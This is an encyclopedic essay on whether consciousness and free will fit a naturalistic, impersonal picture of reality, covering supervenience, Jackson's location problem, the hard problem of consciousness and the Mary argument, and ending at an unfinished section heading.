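# Whether consciousness and free will fit into a naturalistic, impersonal picture of reality

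## What naturalism claims and why its picture is called impersonal

Naturalism is the view that the natural world is all there is, and that the sciences are the best guide to what it contains. On this view, human beings are as much a part of nature as rivers and bacteria. The sciences describe nature from no one's point of view. The laws of motion contain no "here" or "now", and a physiology textbook can be written without the word "I". Several philosophers argue that such a description cannot accommodate conscious experience, the first-person perspective, or free will. In response, naturalists have to show how these things fit, deny that they exist, or give up part of the view. How much they would have to give up depends on what naturalism commits them to, and philosophers have used the word for several different commitments.

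### What exists, and how to find out

The current use of the term "naturalism" goes back to American debates of the first half of the twentieth century. David Papineau, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), names John Dewey, Ernest Nagel, Sidney Hook and Roy Wood Sellars as philosophers who wanted to ally philosophy with science. They held that nature contains everything, and that scientific method should be used to study all of it, including the "human spirit". Papineau points out that the great majority of philosophers today reject supernatural entities and accept that science can discover important truths about people, so this definition excludes hardly any of them.

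Ontological naturalism holds that there are no gods, ghosts or immaterial souls. Methodological naturalism holds that philosophers and scientists seek the same kind of knowledge, and that observation ultimately decides whether they have found it. A philosopher can hold either view without the other. David Lewis believed that everything is physical, but he also inspired a school of philosophers who first analyse everyday concepts, such as free will or knowledge, without appealing to experiment, and only then ask what in the physical world fits them. Someone who accepts only methodological naturalism would have to accept an immaterial soul if the evidence favoured one. The objections about consciousness and free will apply mostly to ontological naturalism.

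Physicalism is the more specific claim that the physical facts fix all the facts. Many nineteenth-century scientists were naturalists without being physicalists in this sense. They believed in special mental and vital forces that were absent from lifeless matter but obeyed strict laws and could be studied scientifically. The contemporary philosopher David Chalmers defends a dualism with a similar structure. DeBrota and List (2026) explain in *Consciousness, Quantum Mechanics, and the Limits of Scientific Objectivism* that Chalmers compares adding experience to the basic inventory of the world with James Clerk Maxwell's adding electromagnetic fields to Newton's inventory.

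Most naturalists went further, mainly because they accepted causal closure, the thesis that every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. Papineau tells the history of this thesis in four stages. The mechanical philosophers of the seventeenth century held that only impacts between particles could move matter, and Leibniz saw that this ruled out Descartes's immaterial mind acting on the body. Newton's physics allowed such influences again, since it set no limit on the kinds of force. The conservation of energy, which physicists accepted by the mid-nineteenth century, then required any mental force to follow deterministic laws. In the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required special forces. The evidence for causal closure is therefore empirical, and much of it is the failure to find exceptions. If every movement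 of an arm has a sufficient physical cause, that gives naturalists reason to think that a mind that moves arms is itself physical.

Causal closure differs from determinism, the thesis that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. Quantum mechanics may well be indeterministic. Even so, Papineau argues that earlier physical circumstances fix the chances of each physical event, and that a non-physical mind could make a difference only by altering those chances.

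### Lewis's dots

Physicalists need to explain what they mean by "fix". Lewis gave the example of a picture made of dots, like those from an old dot-matrix printer. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, or it may show a triangle, but it consists only of a dot or a blank at each point of a grid. Two pictures with the same arrangement of dots could not differ in any of these respects. Philosophers say that the triangle supervenes on the dots. A-facts supervene on B-facts if the A-facts could not differ unless some B-facts differed too. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), Daniel Stoljar uses this idea to define physicalism as true of a world if and only if every possible world that is a physical duplicate of it is a duplicate of it in every respect.

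Physicalists hold that the same physical facts could not come with different experiences in any possible world. A dualist can accept the weaker claim that, given the laws of nature, the same brain state always brings the same experience. List (2023) distinguishes these two claims in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*.

Supervenience is a weaker claim than reduction. A reductionist identifies each mental property with a physical one, or derives the laws of psychology from those of neuroscience using bridging laws. But just as many different arrangements of dots can make a triangle, a human being and an android might both think about the square root of two with nothing physically alike in their heads. Stoljar adds that no physical object is identical with the United States Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, yet a world physically just like this one would contain the same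 court with the same powers. Non-reductive physicalists accept that mental properties depend on physical ones in this way, but deny that the two are identical.

Grounding requires more than supervenience. If one fact grounds another, the second holds because of the first, and supervenience does not guarantee this. Kit Fine's standard example is Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. Any world that contains Socrates also contains the set, so facts about the set supervene on facts about Socrates, yet a set is a very different sort of thing from a man. A dualist might likewise hold that experiences are distinct from brain states but accompany them in every possible world. Some philosophers reply that this position, called necessitation dualism, is incoherent because distinct things cannot have necessary connections. If it is coherent, physicalism must involve more than supervenience.

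List nevertheless works with supervenience because he thinks practically every physicalist is committed to it. Refuting it would also refute stronger versions of physicalism, but a physicalist who established it would still have to answer the necessitation dualist.

The philosopher of science Carl Hempel posed a dilemma about the word "physical". If the physical is whatever present-day physics describes, then physicalism is almost certainly false, because present-day physics is incomplete. If it is whatever a finished physics would describe, then nobody knows what physicalism means, and the thesis risks being trivial, because a finished physics might include minds among its basic entities.

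Some physicalists, including Lewis, hold that present physics is complete enough in the respects that matter. Stoljar objects by pointing to the medieval theory that impetus keeps a thrown stone moving. The theory is false, but if it had been true, impetus would have been a physical property and the world would still have been physical. Other philosophers define the physical as the non-mental. But the vitalists' life force, had it existed, would have been neither physical nor mental, and a physicalist who thinks that pain is a kind of brain activity must count pain as both. Stoljar more modestly suggests that people can understand a concept without being able to define it.

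That is probably enough for the dispute about experience. List's argument depends only on some agreement about what would not count as physical under any ordinary use of the word. The complaint about impersonal description would also apply to a finished physics, provided it was written from no one's point of view.

### The absolute conception and the view from nowhere

The English philosopher Bernard Williams built up the impersonal ideal step by step in a 1978 book on Descartes, and Lynne Rudder Baker sets out his steps in *Cartesianism and the First-Person Perspective*. Two people can represent the world differently, as witnesses on opposite sides of a street might. To understand how both can be representing one reality, a thinker has to form a larger conception that contains both people and their representations. If a third person joins them, the thinker has to form a still larger one.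 The limit of this process is what Williams called the "absolute conception", which includes everyone and describes what is "there anyway", independently of anyone's experience. Williams argued that if knowledge is possible at all, this conception must be possible too.

Williams also saw a difficulty with the idea of an independent reality. If thinkers can specify that reality only as whatever their representations represent, they have no grasp of it apart from those representations and can only compare them with one another. If they can describe it in detail, the description seems to be just another of their own representations. Baker worries instead that the absolute conception includes every person and every person's view of things but presents none of those views from the inside.

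Thomas Nagel calls the ideal of an impersonal picture "the view from nowhere". For DeBrota and List, the objective facts that belong in this picture are broadly those that stay the same from one perspective to another, as Newton's laws do. They suggest that much of the history of astronomy also fits this idea, because people gave up a human-centred picture for an earth-centred one, then a sun-centred one, and finally one with no privileged place in it.

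A simple example shows why leaving out the observer's standpoint served science so well. If someone holds one hand in iced water and the other in hot water, then puts both into a basin of lukewarm water, the water will feel warm to the first hand and cool to the second. A thermometer gives a single reading that anyone can check, and the flow of heat between water and skin explains why the water feels different to each hand. Describing the water this way removes the contradiction and gives people in different places something to agree on. The two sensations still exist, but they are attributed to the person rather than the water, and a complete account of persons would have to explain them.

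An impersonal picture of reality need not be physicalist. DeBrota and List observe that Chalmers's dualism is as impersonal as the physicalism it opposes, since it too lists what exists in one objective world, as a very well-informed outsider might. A successful argument against the impersonal picture would therefore count against Chalmers's dualism as well as physicalism.

In a 1962 essay, Wilfrid Sellars, the son of Roy Wood Sellars, contrasted two images of human beings in the world. The manifest image is the one familiar from everyday life. Its basic objects are persons, who perceive, deliberate and act for reasons, along with the coloured, solid things around them. The scientific image explains what people observe by postulating things they cannot observe, such as particles and fields. The manifest image also includes careful observation and much reasoning from it, and philosophers have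 refined it for centuries, so Sellars did not consider it crude or superstitious. The difficulty is that each image is supposed to be complete, and Sellars wanted philosophers to join them in a single view.

Owen Flanagan draws a harsher contrast in *Competing Images*, the introduction to *The Problem of the Soul*. His "humanistic image" contains a non-physical mind and a free will that can circumvent natural law. He rejects both but keeps persons, whom he describes as conscious social animals that deliberate, reason and choose. But Sellars's manifest image does not require a soul, so rejecting souls does not settle whether the persons in it have a place in the scientific image.

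### One scene, described twice

Ruth wakes at three in the morning with a sharp pain low on the right side of her abdomen and wonders whether to call a doctor. The last time she called, it was nothing. She lies there for ten minutes and then picks up the phone.

An impersonal account of those ten minutes could include the inflamed tissue, the signals travelling up the spinal cord, the brain activity involved in weighing a false alarm against a burst appendix, and the contraction of the muscles that lifted the phone. It could also include psychological facts, such as Ruth's fear that she was seriously ill and her memory of an embarrassing visit. A stranger in another country could read all this and understand why she called when she did.

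The account seems to leave out how the pain felt. A state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with pain. The account does contain the sentence "Ruth is in pain", but that is as true for her sleeping neighbour as it is for her. She goes to the phone because she thinks "I am in pain". Her first-person perspective is the point of view from which she experiences the world and can think of herself as "I". Nagel thinks that an impersonal account omits a further fact here, but many philosophers disagree.

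While she lay there, Ruth also assumed that she could either call or wait, and that the choice was up to her. Free will is this kind of control over one's actions, the kind people usually think moral responsibility requires. If determinism is true, the state of the world long before her birth, together with the laws of nature, already fixed that she would call.

So far, the impersonal description only seems to leave out Ruth's pain and deliberation. A description can include a thing while leaving out one way of knowing it. The formula H₂O doesn't convey what it is like to drink water when thirsty, but it still describes water. A physicalist will say that the description already includes Ruth's pain, as a state of her brain, and her deliberation, as one of the causes of the call. The physicalist's critics have to show that something is missing from the world as described, and not just from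 the wording.

### How philosophers divide

In 2020 PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy, invited 7,685 academic philosophers to take a survey, and 1,785 completed it. The *Survey Results* give the percentage of respondents who accept or lean towards each answer.

| Question | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Mind | physicalism 51.9, non-physicalism 32.1 |
| Metaphilosophy | naturalism 50.2, non-naturalism 31.1 |
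| Consciousness | functionalism 33.0, dualism 22.0, identity theory 13.3, panpsychism 7.5, eliminativism 4.5 |
| Is there a hard problem of consciousness? | yes 62.4, no 29.8 |
| Zombies | conceivable but not possible 36.5, possible 24.4, inconceivable 16.4 |
| Free will | compatibilism 59.2, libertarianism 18.8, no free will 11.2 |
| God | atheism 66.9, theism 18.9 |

Functionalists define mental states by what causes them and what they do, while identity theorists equate experiences with brain states. Dualists think experience is something beyond the physical, panpsychists attribute it to the basic constituents of matter, and eliminativists deny that it exists. The hard problem is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. A zombie is an imaginary physical duplicate of a person that has no experience. Compatibilists think free will can exist even if determinism is true.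 Libertarians, in this debate, think free will exists and requires determinism to be false.

The question about naturalism was listed under "metaphilosophy", so some respondents may have taken it to be about method rather than what exists. Naturalists were still much more likely to be physicalists (a correlation of 0.62), and theists were much less likely (−0.52). The share of philosophers who accept physicalism and the share who think there is a hard problem of consciousness add up to more than 100%, so some evidently hold both views.

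Opinion was fairly stable between 2009 and 2020. Among comparable departments, support for physicalism rose from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent, and support for compatibilism from 59.1 to 62.8 per cent. However, fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey, about four in five respondents identified with the analytic tradition, and specialists in metaphysics and epistemology were more likely than others to respond. Statistical corrections for such biases lower support for physicalism by about two percentage points and for dualism by about four.

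PhilPapers describes the 2020 survey as its most recent. *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) reports a newer survey of laypeople, who answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion, such as whether physical substrates are necessary and sufficient for each. Participants generally attributed physical properties to digestion, but their judgments about consciousness were mixed.

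## The location problem and the possible answers to it

A physicalist who describes Ruth's night in terms of tissue, nerves and muscles still has to say where her pain and her choice are in that description. The philosopher Frank Jackson calls this the location problem, and in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998) he proposed a general method for solving it. Anyone who claims that a short list of basic ingredients makes up the whole world faces this problem. If pain is not on the list, either some arrangement of the things on the list amounts to pain, or there is no pain.

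Jackson calls theories of this sort "serious metaphysics". *A Defense of Conceptual Analysis* (2007), a seminar handout on his argument, gives three examples: physicalism, Descartes's dualism, and the idealism of George Berkeley, who held that only minds and their ideas exist. Dualists and idealists therefore have location problems too. Berkeley, for example, had to explain how tables fit into a world of minds and ideas.

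### Entry by entailment

In Jackson's sense, one sentence entails another if there is no possible world in which the first is true and the second is false. To show that physicalists need entailments, he starts from a definition of physicalism like Stoljar's, except that it covers only minimal physical duplicates of the actual world. These contain everything physical that the actual world contains, and nothing beyond what those physical things require. The definition has this restriction because some possible world might match ours physically and also contain a ghost. Physicalists can accept that possibility and still hold that the actual world has no ghosts.

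Suppose someone wrote out the complete physical story of the world, a statement true of the actual world and its minimal physical duplicates and false of every other world. If physicalism is true, any world that fits the story is exactly like this one, so it contains Ruth and her pain. "Ruth is in pain" is therefore true in every world where the story is true, which means that the story entails the sentence. The same reasoning works for any other truth. Jackson calls the result "entry by entailment", meaning that a physicalist can accept that something exists only if the physical story entails that it does.

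This argument is hard to fault, partly because it does little more than spell out what physicalists already believe. Most of the controversy concerns Jackson's account of how to establish the entailments.

### From common opinion to a physical realizer

Jackson thinks philosophers have to begin by analysing concepts. He compares them to bounty hunters, who are after a man, not a wanted poster, but have to study the poster to catch him. A physicalist who hopes to find free will in the brain likewise needs some idea of what would count as finding it.

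In this method, the philosopher asks competent speakers whether they would apply a word in various possible cases, sets aside answers that rest on confusion, and looks for the hypothesis that makes best sense of the rest. The result is a body of shared beliefs about the phenomenon, called its "folk theory".

The philosopher then turns the folk theory into a functional definition, using a technique that Lewis took from Frank Ramsey. She writes the shared beliefs about, say, yellowness as one long sentence, T(yellowness), and replaces the word "yellowness" with a variable. Yellowness is then the x such that T(x), meaning whatever property fits the beliefs. Finding that property, called the realizer, is a task for science.

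Stephen Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best*, a critical notice of Jackson's book, sets out Jackson's argument about colour. People take yellowness to be the property that objects present to them when those objects look yellow. An object can present a property to someone only if the property helps cause the experience. The only causes of things looking yellow are complexes of physical properties, so yellowness is a complex of physical properties. Oddly, this implies that looking at a lemon does not reveal what yellowness essentially is, but Jackson denies that the folk theory ever included that idea.

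Yablo doubts that the shared belief can establish so much. People likewise believe that bitterness is the property objects present when they taste bitter. Yet a bitter chemical would stop being bitter if it came to taste different to people in general, whereas a red object would not stop being red merely because people's experience of it changed.

For free will, the task is to show that true physical premises entail "Ruth called the doctor freely", where "freely" has its ordinary meaning. Jackson allows a philosopher to switch to a nearby concept that plays the same theoretical role if it turns out that people ordinarily mean something incompatible with determinism. But he holds that someone who gives up too many of the shared beliefs has changed the subject. The handout objects that a philosopher who gives "free action" a new meaning has introduced a different expression that sounds the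 same, rather than corrected the folk theory.

### Water

This method seems to have a simple counterexample. "H₂O covers most of the Earth" entails "Water covers most of the Earth", but chemists could discover this only by experiment, not by reflecting on the word "water". The American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that "Water is H₂O" is still a necessary truth. The word "water" names the same substance whichever possible world people are discussing, so if that substance is H₂O, there is no possible world in which water is anything else. Philosophers call a truth a posteriori if people can know it only through observation, and a priori if they can know it without observation. Kripke's example is both necessary and a posteriori, and many physicalists say the same of the claim that pain is brain activity.

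Jackson replies by filling in the missing steps:

1. H₂O covers most of the Earth.
2. H₂O is the watery stuff.
3. If there is any watery stuff, it is water.
4. So water covers most of the Earth.

"Watery" is short for the description people used to identify water before they knew any chemistry: it is drinkable, falls from the sky, fills the oceans and is liquid at room temperature. In *A priori deducibility and fundamental facts*, Wolfgang Schwarz labels the first two premises a posteriori physical truths and the third an a priori conceptual truth. The experiments were necessary because people did not know premise 2. Anyone who has that physical information and understands the word "water" can deduce the conclusion.

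Premise 3 is a priori but not necessary. Some other liquid might have filled the oceans, and then the watery stuff would not have been what people here call "water". They can still know premise 3 without an experiment, because it reflects how they chose to use the word. In a later essay, *Physicalism and the A Priori*, Jackson supports this with a joke about the chemists who established that water is H₂O. Nobody thinks they should have run another experiment to check that the watery stuff they were testing was water.

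Speakers may differ over the details, and some may use "water" for the watery stuff they have mostly been acquainted with, which depends on the speaker's own position. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, accept that readers of a complete objective description of the universe could not deduce from it that water is H₂O. If another inhabited planet had a different liquid in its oceans, they could not tell from the description which planet was theirs. So even the deduction about water requires a small first-personal addition to the impersonal picture, a "you are here" marker consisting of two truths of the form "I am A" and "now is B". The description also needs a "that's all" clause, since a list of everything physical leaves open whether there are angels as well.

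Chalmers and Jackson hold that people can grasp a concept firmly enough to apply it to a fully described case without being able to define it, so they do not require exact definitions. Suppose Smith has good evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones has no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Readers can judge that Smith does not know what he inferred, even though four decades of attempts to define knowledge had produced no generally accepted definition.

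### Whether the entailment must be a priori

Entry by entailment requires only that the physical story could not be true without the rest being true too. Jackson adds that, if physicalism is true, an ideal reasoner could deduce the rest a priori. Many physicalists accept the first claim and reject the second. According to Papineau's *What Exactly is the Explanatory Gap*, orthodox materialists think we can discover an identity between pain and, say, the firing of C-fibres (a type of nerve fibre) only through science, not by reflecting on concepts. Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker go further and deny that even the facts about water follow a priori from microphysics. The water example matters because some arguments against physicalism depend on a contrast between water and consciousness, as Thomas Polger explains in *H2O, ‘Water’, and Transparent Reduction*.

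Jackson argues for the a priori claim from what it takes to understand a sentence. The set of possible worlds that make "Water covers most of the Earth" true depends on the speaker's surroundings, in particular on what the watery stuff in them is. Someone who understands the sentence knows how this dependence works. If physicalism is true, the facts about the surroundings are physical too. A speaker with all the physical information could therefore work out which worlds fit the physical story and which contain pain, and would see that every world that fits the story contains pain.

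Yablo rejects the last step. For more than two centuries, mathematicians knew what an even number was and what a sum of two primes was without being able to tell whether every even number above two is such a sum. In the same way, a person can know what it takes for a world to contain pain without being able to recognise those worlds from a list of physical facts. Yablo says that physicalism is a theory about what exists, and that it does not follow that ordinary speakers must think of pain in physical terms to understand the word.

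He also points to the 1950s, when philosophers debated whether pains were identical with brain states. Both sides assumed that science would find correlations between the two. One side might favour identity because it made for a simpler theory, while the other thought that pains and brain states merely went together. Each side understood what the other meant by "pain", and they disagreed about which conclusion was more reasonable. Jackson seems committed to saying that they meant different things by the word.

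In *Commentary on Frank Jackson's From Metaphysics to Ethics*, Katalin Balog (2001) says the deduction would work only if every concept could be defined in the vocabulary of fundamental physics, plus logic, mathematics and a few neutral notions such as cause. Definitions linking physical and everyday terms usually explain the physical terms using the everyday ones. She calls Jackson's thesis "an article of faith". *Blocking the A Priori Passage* makes the related objection that the reasoner needs principles linking microphysics to everyday objects, which Chalmers and Jackson cannot supply without making their position trivial.

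In his later essay Jackson answers by turning from words to properties. If being in pain is a certain physical property, then a world with that physical property but without pain would both have and lack the same property, which people can rule out a priori. He concludes that "a posteriori physicalism" can only be a view about mental words or concepts. Such a view does not directly answer arguments about properties, such as his own earlier argument about Mary, a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen any. His opponents can reply that only sentences and thoughts are a priori, so the question was always about words and concepts.

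The critics have the stronger argument about ideal deduction. A physicalist is committed to the necessity, but Jackson's account of understanding does not show that speakers could therefore carry out the deduction. His analysis of the water example still causes trouble for the critics, though. People who knew no chemistry could identify water by a description, and H₂O turned out to fit it. If pain is like water, some brain state should turn out to fit a description of pain in terms of what it does. Physicalists who think that no such description captures how pain feels cannot use water as their model, and need another explanation of why pain is identical to a brain state.

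### The other answers

Finding a location is the most ambitious response to the problem. It requires the work described above, and the philosopher risks finding something too unlike what people were asking about.

A naturalist can instead deny that the phenomenon exists. Witches have no place in the scientific picture, but historians still explain why people believed in them. Similarly, someone who denies free will has to explain why deliberating feels the way it does, and what becomes of praise and blame. Such an explanation is harder to find for pain, because it is not obvious how someone could seem to be in agony and be wrong about it. Mihretu Guta (2011), in *Frank Jackson's Location Problem and Argument from the Self*, objects to Jackson's claim that physicalists should eliminate whatever they cannot locate. He defends the view that the self has a body but is not identical with the body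 or any part of it, and he treats physicalism's failure to accommodate such a self as evidence against physicalism. The same reasoning applies to pain if someone is more certain of being in pain than of any metaphysical theory.

Another option is to add to the inventory, as Chalmers does with experience. He gives up physicalism but can still call himself a naturalist, since he expects laws to connect experiences with brain states. If causal closure holds, he also has to explain what experience contributes to Ruth's picking up the phone. A libertarian who adds a special power of choice faces the same difficulty. Some theists, including J. P. Moreland, argue that such additions fit better in a world made by God.

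#### A place that human minds cannot find

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argues that consciousness has a natural explanation that human beings will never understand. He calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot produce a concept of that property. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn holds that some natural property of the brain, which he calls P, accounts for consciousness, and that human minds are closed to P.

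Introspection cannot reveal P, because it makes people aware of their experiences but not of how those experiences depend on the brain. Analysing the concept of pain will not help either. McGinn finds it astonishing that functionalists expect it to, since the answer would then have been contained in everyone's concepts all along. He does not expect observation of the brain to succeed either, because it leads only to further concepts of things in space. He also argues from the case of bats, which find their way by echoes. A theory that fully explained how a bat's brain produces its experiences would presumably tell people what those experiences are like, but people cannot form the concept of an experience so unlike their own.

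In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn (1993) extends the idea to free will and several other topics. He imagines intelligent beings who cannot conceive of gaps inside solid objects. They would be baffled that objects can be compressed or divided, and might suspect a miracle, because they lacked a simple atomic theory. He suggests that philosophers may be in the same position when they ask how a choice can be free in a world of causes. In *The Problem of Philosophy* he cites the linguist Noam Chomsky, who thinks that the correct theory of free creative action, such as ordinary speech, may lie beyond human intelligence.

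This answer lets a naturalist keep both consciousness and naturalism, but it gives up any prospect of showing that they fit. Asier Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, replies that McGinn himself acknowledges that the thesis expresses an intuition and is not properly an argument. Arias Domínguez also objects that the thesis is hard to square with intellectual history. McGinn's own example supports this second objection, since he mentions that John Locke thought the true science of matter would always be out of reach and concedes that Locke now appears to have been wrong. McGinn also assumes that P exists, because he thinks a brute connection between brain and experience would be too much like a miracle. Dualists who accept basic laws linking the two will not grant him that.

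#### Rejecting the question

Huw Price, another Australian philosopher, calls the same puzzle the placement problem and thinks it rests on a mistake about language. Philosophers usually start by noticing that people talk about minds, values or choices. They then assume that this talk aims to represent something, and look for that thing in the world of science. Price calls the general assumption representationalism. He prefers a deflationary view, on which calling "Ruth chose freely" true only repeats that Ruth chose freely and makes no claim about how words relate to the world. A theorist who accepts this can no longer infer from the use of a word that there is an object science must find.

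Price remains a naturalist, but a "subject naturalist" and not an "object naturalist". An object naturalist asks where things such as free choices are in the world that science describes. A subject naturalist starts from human beings as natural creatures and asks what their various ways of talking do for them. *Anti-Representationalism, Naturalism, and Placement Metaphysics* describes this programme as global expressivism. Some philosophers already hold that moral statements express attitudes and do not report facts, and Price would explain all talk by its function. On this view, calling Ruth's action free might serve to hold her answerable for it. Price also argues that object naturalists cannot apply their method to words such as "refers", because they must rely on reference to set up the problem.

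Critics have challenged both arguments, and Price (2014) replies to objections from Diego Lawler and Eleonora Orlando in *Representationalism Revisited*. One way to resist Price is to start from the things themselves rather than from language, which seems especially natural for pain. Ruth would have woken up hurting even if she had never learned the word "pain", and it would still make sense to ask how her pain was related to her nerves. Price's approach looks more promising for free will, because so much of the point of that notion comes from the practice of holding people responsible.

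Liberal naturalists reject the question for another reason. Mario De Caro and David Macarthur use the name for the view that nature contains more than the natural sciences describe. They say that persons, reasons and values are not supernatural, but that people understand them through ordinary life and the humanities as well as science. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), distinguishes explaining an event by natural laws from making sense of an action by the agent's reasons. He argues that human beings learn to respond to reasons as they grow up, and that this "second nature" is as natural to them as digestion. Carl Sachs's *The Shape of a Good Question* (2011) presents McDowell's purpose as relieving an anxiety about how people can experience the world at all.

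Liberal naturalists agree that there is only the natural world but weaken the claim that the sciences are the best guide to it. A physicalist will ask them whether two physically identical worlds could differ in their reasons or experiences. If they could not, liberal naturalists still have to explain why reasons and experiences depend on the physical facts. If they could, liberal naturalists have added something to the physical facts, and they face the same questions about causal closure as Chalmers.

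### How to judge a proposed location

Someone who claims to have located pain or free choice in the physical world has to show that no minimal physical duplicate of the world could lack it. Lewis's triangle easily meets this requirement, since nobody can describe a grid with the same dots and no triangle. One coherent case of such a duplicate without pain would refute the claim to have located pain, though philosophers disagree about whether the case must be possible or only conceivable.

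The thing found must also be recognisably what people were asking about. A philosopher could define a free action as any action that nobody forces on the agent at gunpoint, and could easily find physical examples. But this definition would count a man's compulsive hand-washing as free, and most people would conclude that it doesn't capture what they mean by freedom. There is no exact limit to how much of the folk theory a philosopher may revise, but the more she revises it, the closer she comes to denying the original phenomenon.

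A functional definition succeeds only if it has a realizer, something that plays the role it describes. Jackson admits that colour would be an illusion if the things that look yellow had no interesting physical property in common. A functional definition of free choice would fail in the same way if nothing in the brain played the role it assigns to deliberation.

A correlation alone does not establish that the realizer and the phenomenon are the same thing. Scans might show that Ruth's C-fibres fire when and only when she is in pain, but Chalmers would expect that result as much as any physicalist. Chemists could use the structure of H₂O to explain why water freezes, boils and dissolves salt, along with everything else in the old description of water. A physicalist who cannot give such an explanation of how pain feels has to support the identity indirectly, for instance by arguing that it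 is the simplest way to let pain move Ruth's hand without violating causal closure.

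## Phenomenal consciousness and the physicalist replies

Biologists identified genes in much the same way as chemists identified water. They defined a gene as the unit of hereditary transmission, discovered that stretches of DNA transmit hereditary traits, and concluded that genes are stretches of DNA. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* uses this example to show how a functional definition and the discovery of a realizer together yield an identity.

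To treat Ruth's pain in this way, a physicalist needs a functional definition of pain. An obvious one is that pain is a state that bodily damage causes and that makes people wince, complain and protect the injured part. Many philosophers object that this definition omits how pain feels, which is what they wanted the physicalist to locate.

Thomas Nagel gave the best-known statement of this objection in a 1974 essay about bats. There is presumably something it is like for a bat to hunt by echolocation. A zoologist could learn everything about the bat's brain, biochemistry and evolution and still have no idea what it is like. Nagel thought that people can fully grasp facts about an experience only from a point of view similar to the subject's, whereas scientists make progress by moving away from particular points of view. He thought physicalism might still be true even though people cannot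 yet understand how, just as the earliest Greek philosophers could not have understood how matter could be energy.

### Structure and function

In 1995 Chalmers gave the difficulty its usual name, "the hard problem of consciousness". He contrasted it with the "easy" problems of explaining how the brain discriminates between stimuli, integrates information, reports its own states and controls behaviour. These may take neuroscientists a century to solve, but they know what a solution would look like, namely a mechanism that does the job. The hard problem is to explain why experience accompanies any of this activity. Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, turns the contrast into an argument:

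1. A physical account of something can explain its structure and its function, but nothing else.
2. Someone could explain all the structure and function in a brain and still not have explained consciousness.
3. Therefore consciousness has no physical explanation.

"Structure" here means arrangement in space and time, and "function" means causal role. To also conclude that physicalism is false, he has to add the premise that whatever physical accounts cannot explain is not physical.

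A better physics seems unlikely to refute premise 1, though a physicalist might hope it will. Physicists describe particles and fields by where they are and by properties such as mass and charge, which they define by their effects. Relativity and quantum mechanics added only new structures and new laws of change. People can deduce surprising things from such descriptions, including much of chemistry and biology, but they always deduce more structure and behaviour. Chalmers allows one exception, a physics that also describes the inner nature of whatever has mass and charge.

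The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects premise 2. He imagines a vitalist who insists that biologists have explained growth, metabolism and reproduction but not life itself. Dennett thinks that believers in the hard problem are confused in the same way as this vitalist. Chalmers, in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness*, replies that real vitalists, unlike Dennett's imaginary one, wanted the functions explained, because they doubted that a merely physical system could grow and reproduce. The English philosopher C. D. Broad, who was a vitalist, took "being alive" to mean behaving in certain ways, but he did not think the same was true of being conscious.

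Dennett also reports that when he examines his own experience he finds only reactions and abilities, such as being moved to tears, and that nothing would remain without them. Chalmers answers with a comparison he got from Gregg Rosenberg. Subtracting the hue from a colour might leave nothing visible, but colours also have brightness and saturation. Chalmers concedes that his arguments start from a notion of consciousness that he has explicitly separated from every functional notion, and Dennett does not accept that anyone is conscious in that sense. Chalmers's best support is that most people, when asked, think something besides the functions needs explaining, which puts the burden of proof on Dennett but doesn't refute him.

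Joseph Levine drew a more cautious conclusion in 1983, when he introduced the phrase "explanatory gap". He holds that a good explanation lets people deduce what it explains. Someone who knows that lightning is an electrical discharge, and that atmospheric conditions were right for a large discharge at noon, can deduce that there was lightning at noon. If no such deduction is possible, either the description of the mechanism is incomplete, the process is random and only a probability can be deduced, or some unknown factor is at work. Levine argues that in the case of pain, no amount of detail about the nerves settles whether the person feels anything. He concludes that nobody has an adequate explanation of consciousness. A physicalist can agree and still hold that pain is a brain state. To show that physicalism is false, an opponent has to argue from this gap in explanation to a real difference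 between conscious states and physical ones.

### Mary

Jackson tried to do this with a story he published in 1982. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. From books and a black-and-white television she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato.

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows all the physical facts.
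2. She does not know all the facts, because she learns what it is like to see red when she sees the tomato.
3. So there are facts that are not physical.

Broad had made a similar point in 1925 about an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability, who could work out the structure of ammonia but not its smell. Knut Nordby, a completely colour-blind Norwegian scientist who studied the physiology of colour vision, was in a real situation somewhat like Mary's, and he wrote an essay comparing his situation with hers.

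Dennett denies that Mary learns anything. He thinks readers imagine someone who knows a great deal, and forget that she knows everything physical. If her captors tried to trick her with a blue banana, he argues, she would notice at once, because she knows exactly what effects blue and yellow objects have on her nervous system and can tell which effects she is undergoing. This may be right, but it doesn't show that she learns nothing. Mary could work out from her own reactions that the banana is blue and still be learning for the first time what blue looks like.

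#### A new ability

David Lewis and Laurence Nemirow accept that Mary gains new knowledge but deny that she learns a fact. On their view, knowing what it is like to see red is being able to recognise, remember and imagine the experience. Someone who has read every book about cycling still has to learn to ride, and learning to ride does not teach him a fact that the books left out. If Mary's new knowledge is of this kind, premise 2 is false.

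The proposal fits only part of what happens to Mary. While she looks at one of the thousands of shades of red that people can tell apart, she knows what it is like to see it. A minute later she may be unable to imagine that shade or pick it out from its neighbours on a colour chart, so her knowledge did not consist in those abilities. She may also think, "So this is what my mother saw when she looked at tomatoes." That thought could be false, since her mother might have been colour-blind. Abilities are not true or false, so Mary seems to have acquired a belief as well.

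#### An old fact in a new guise

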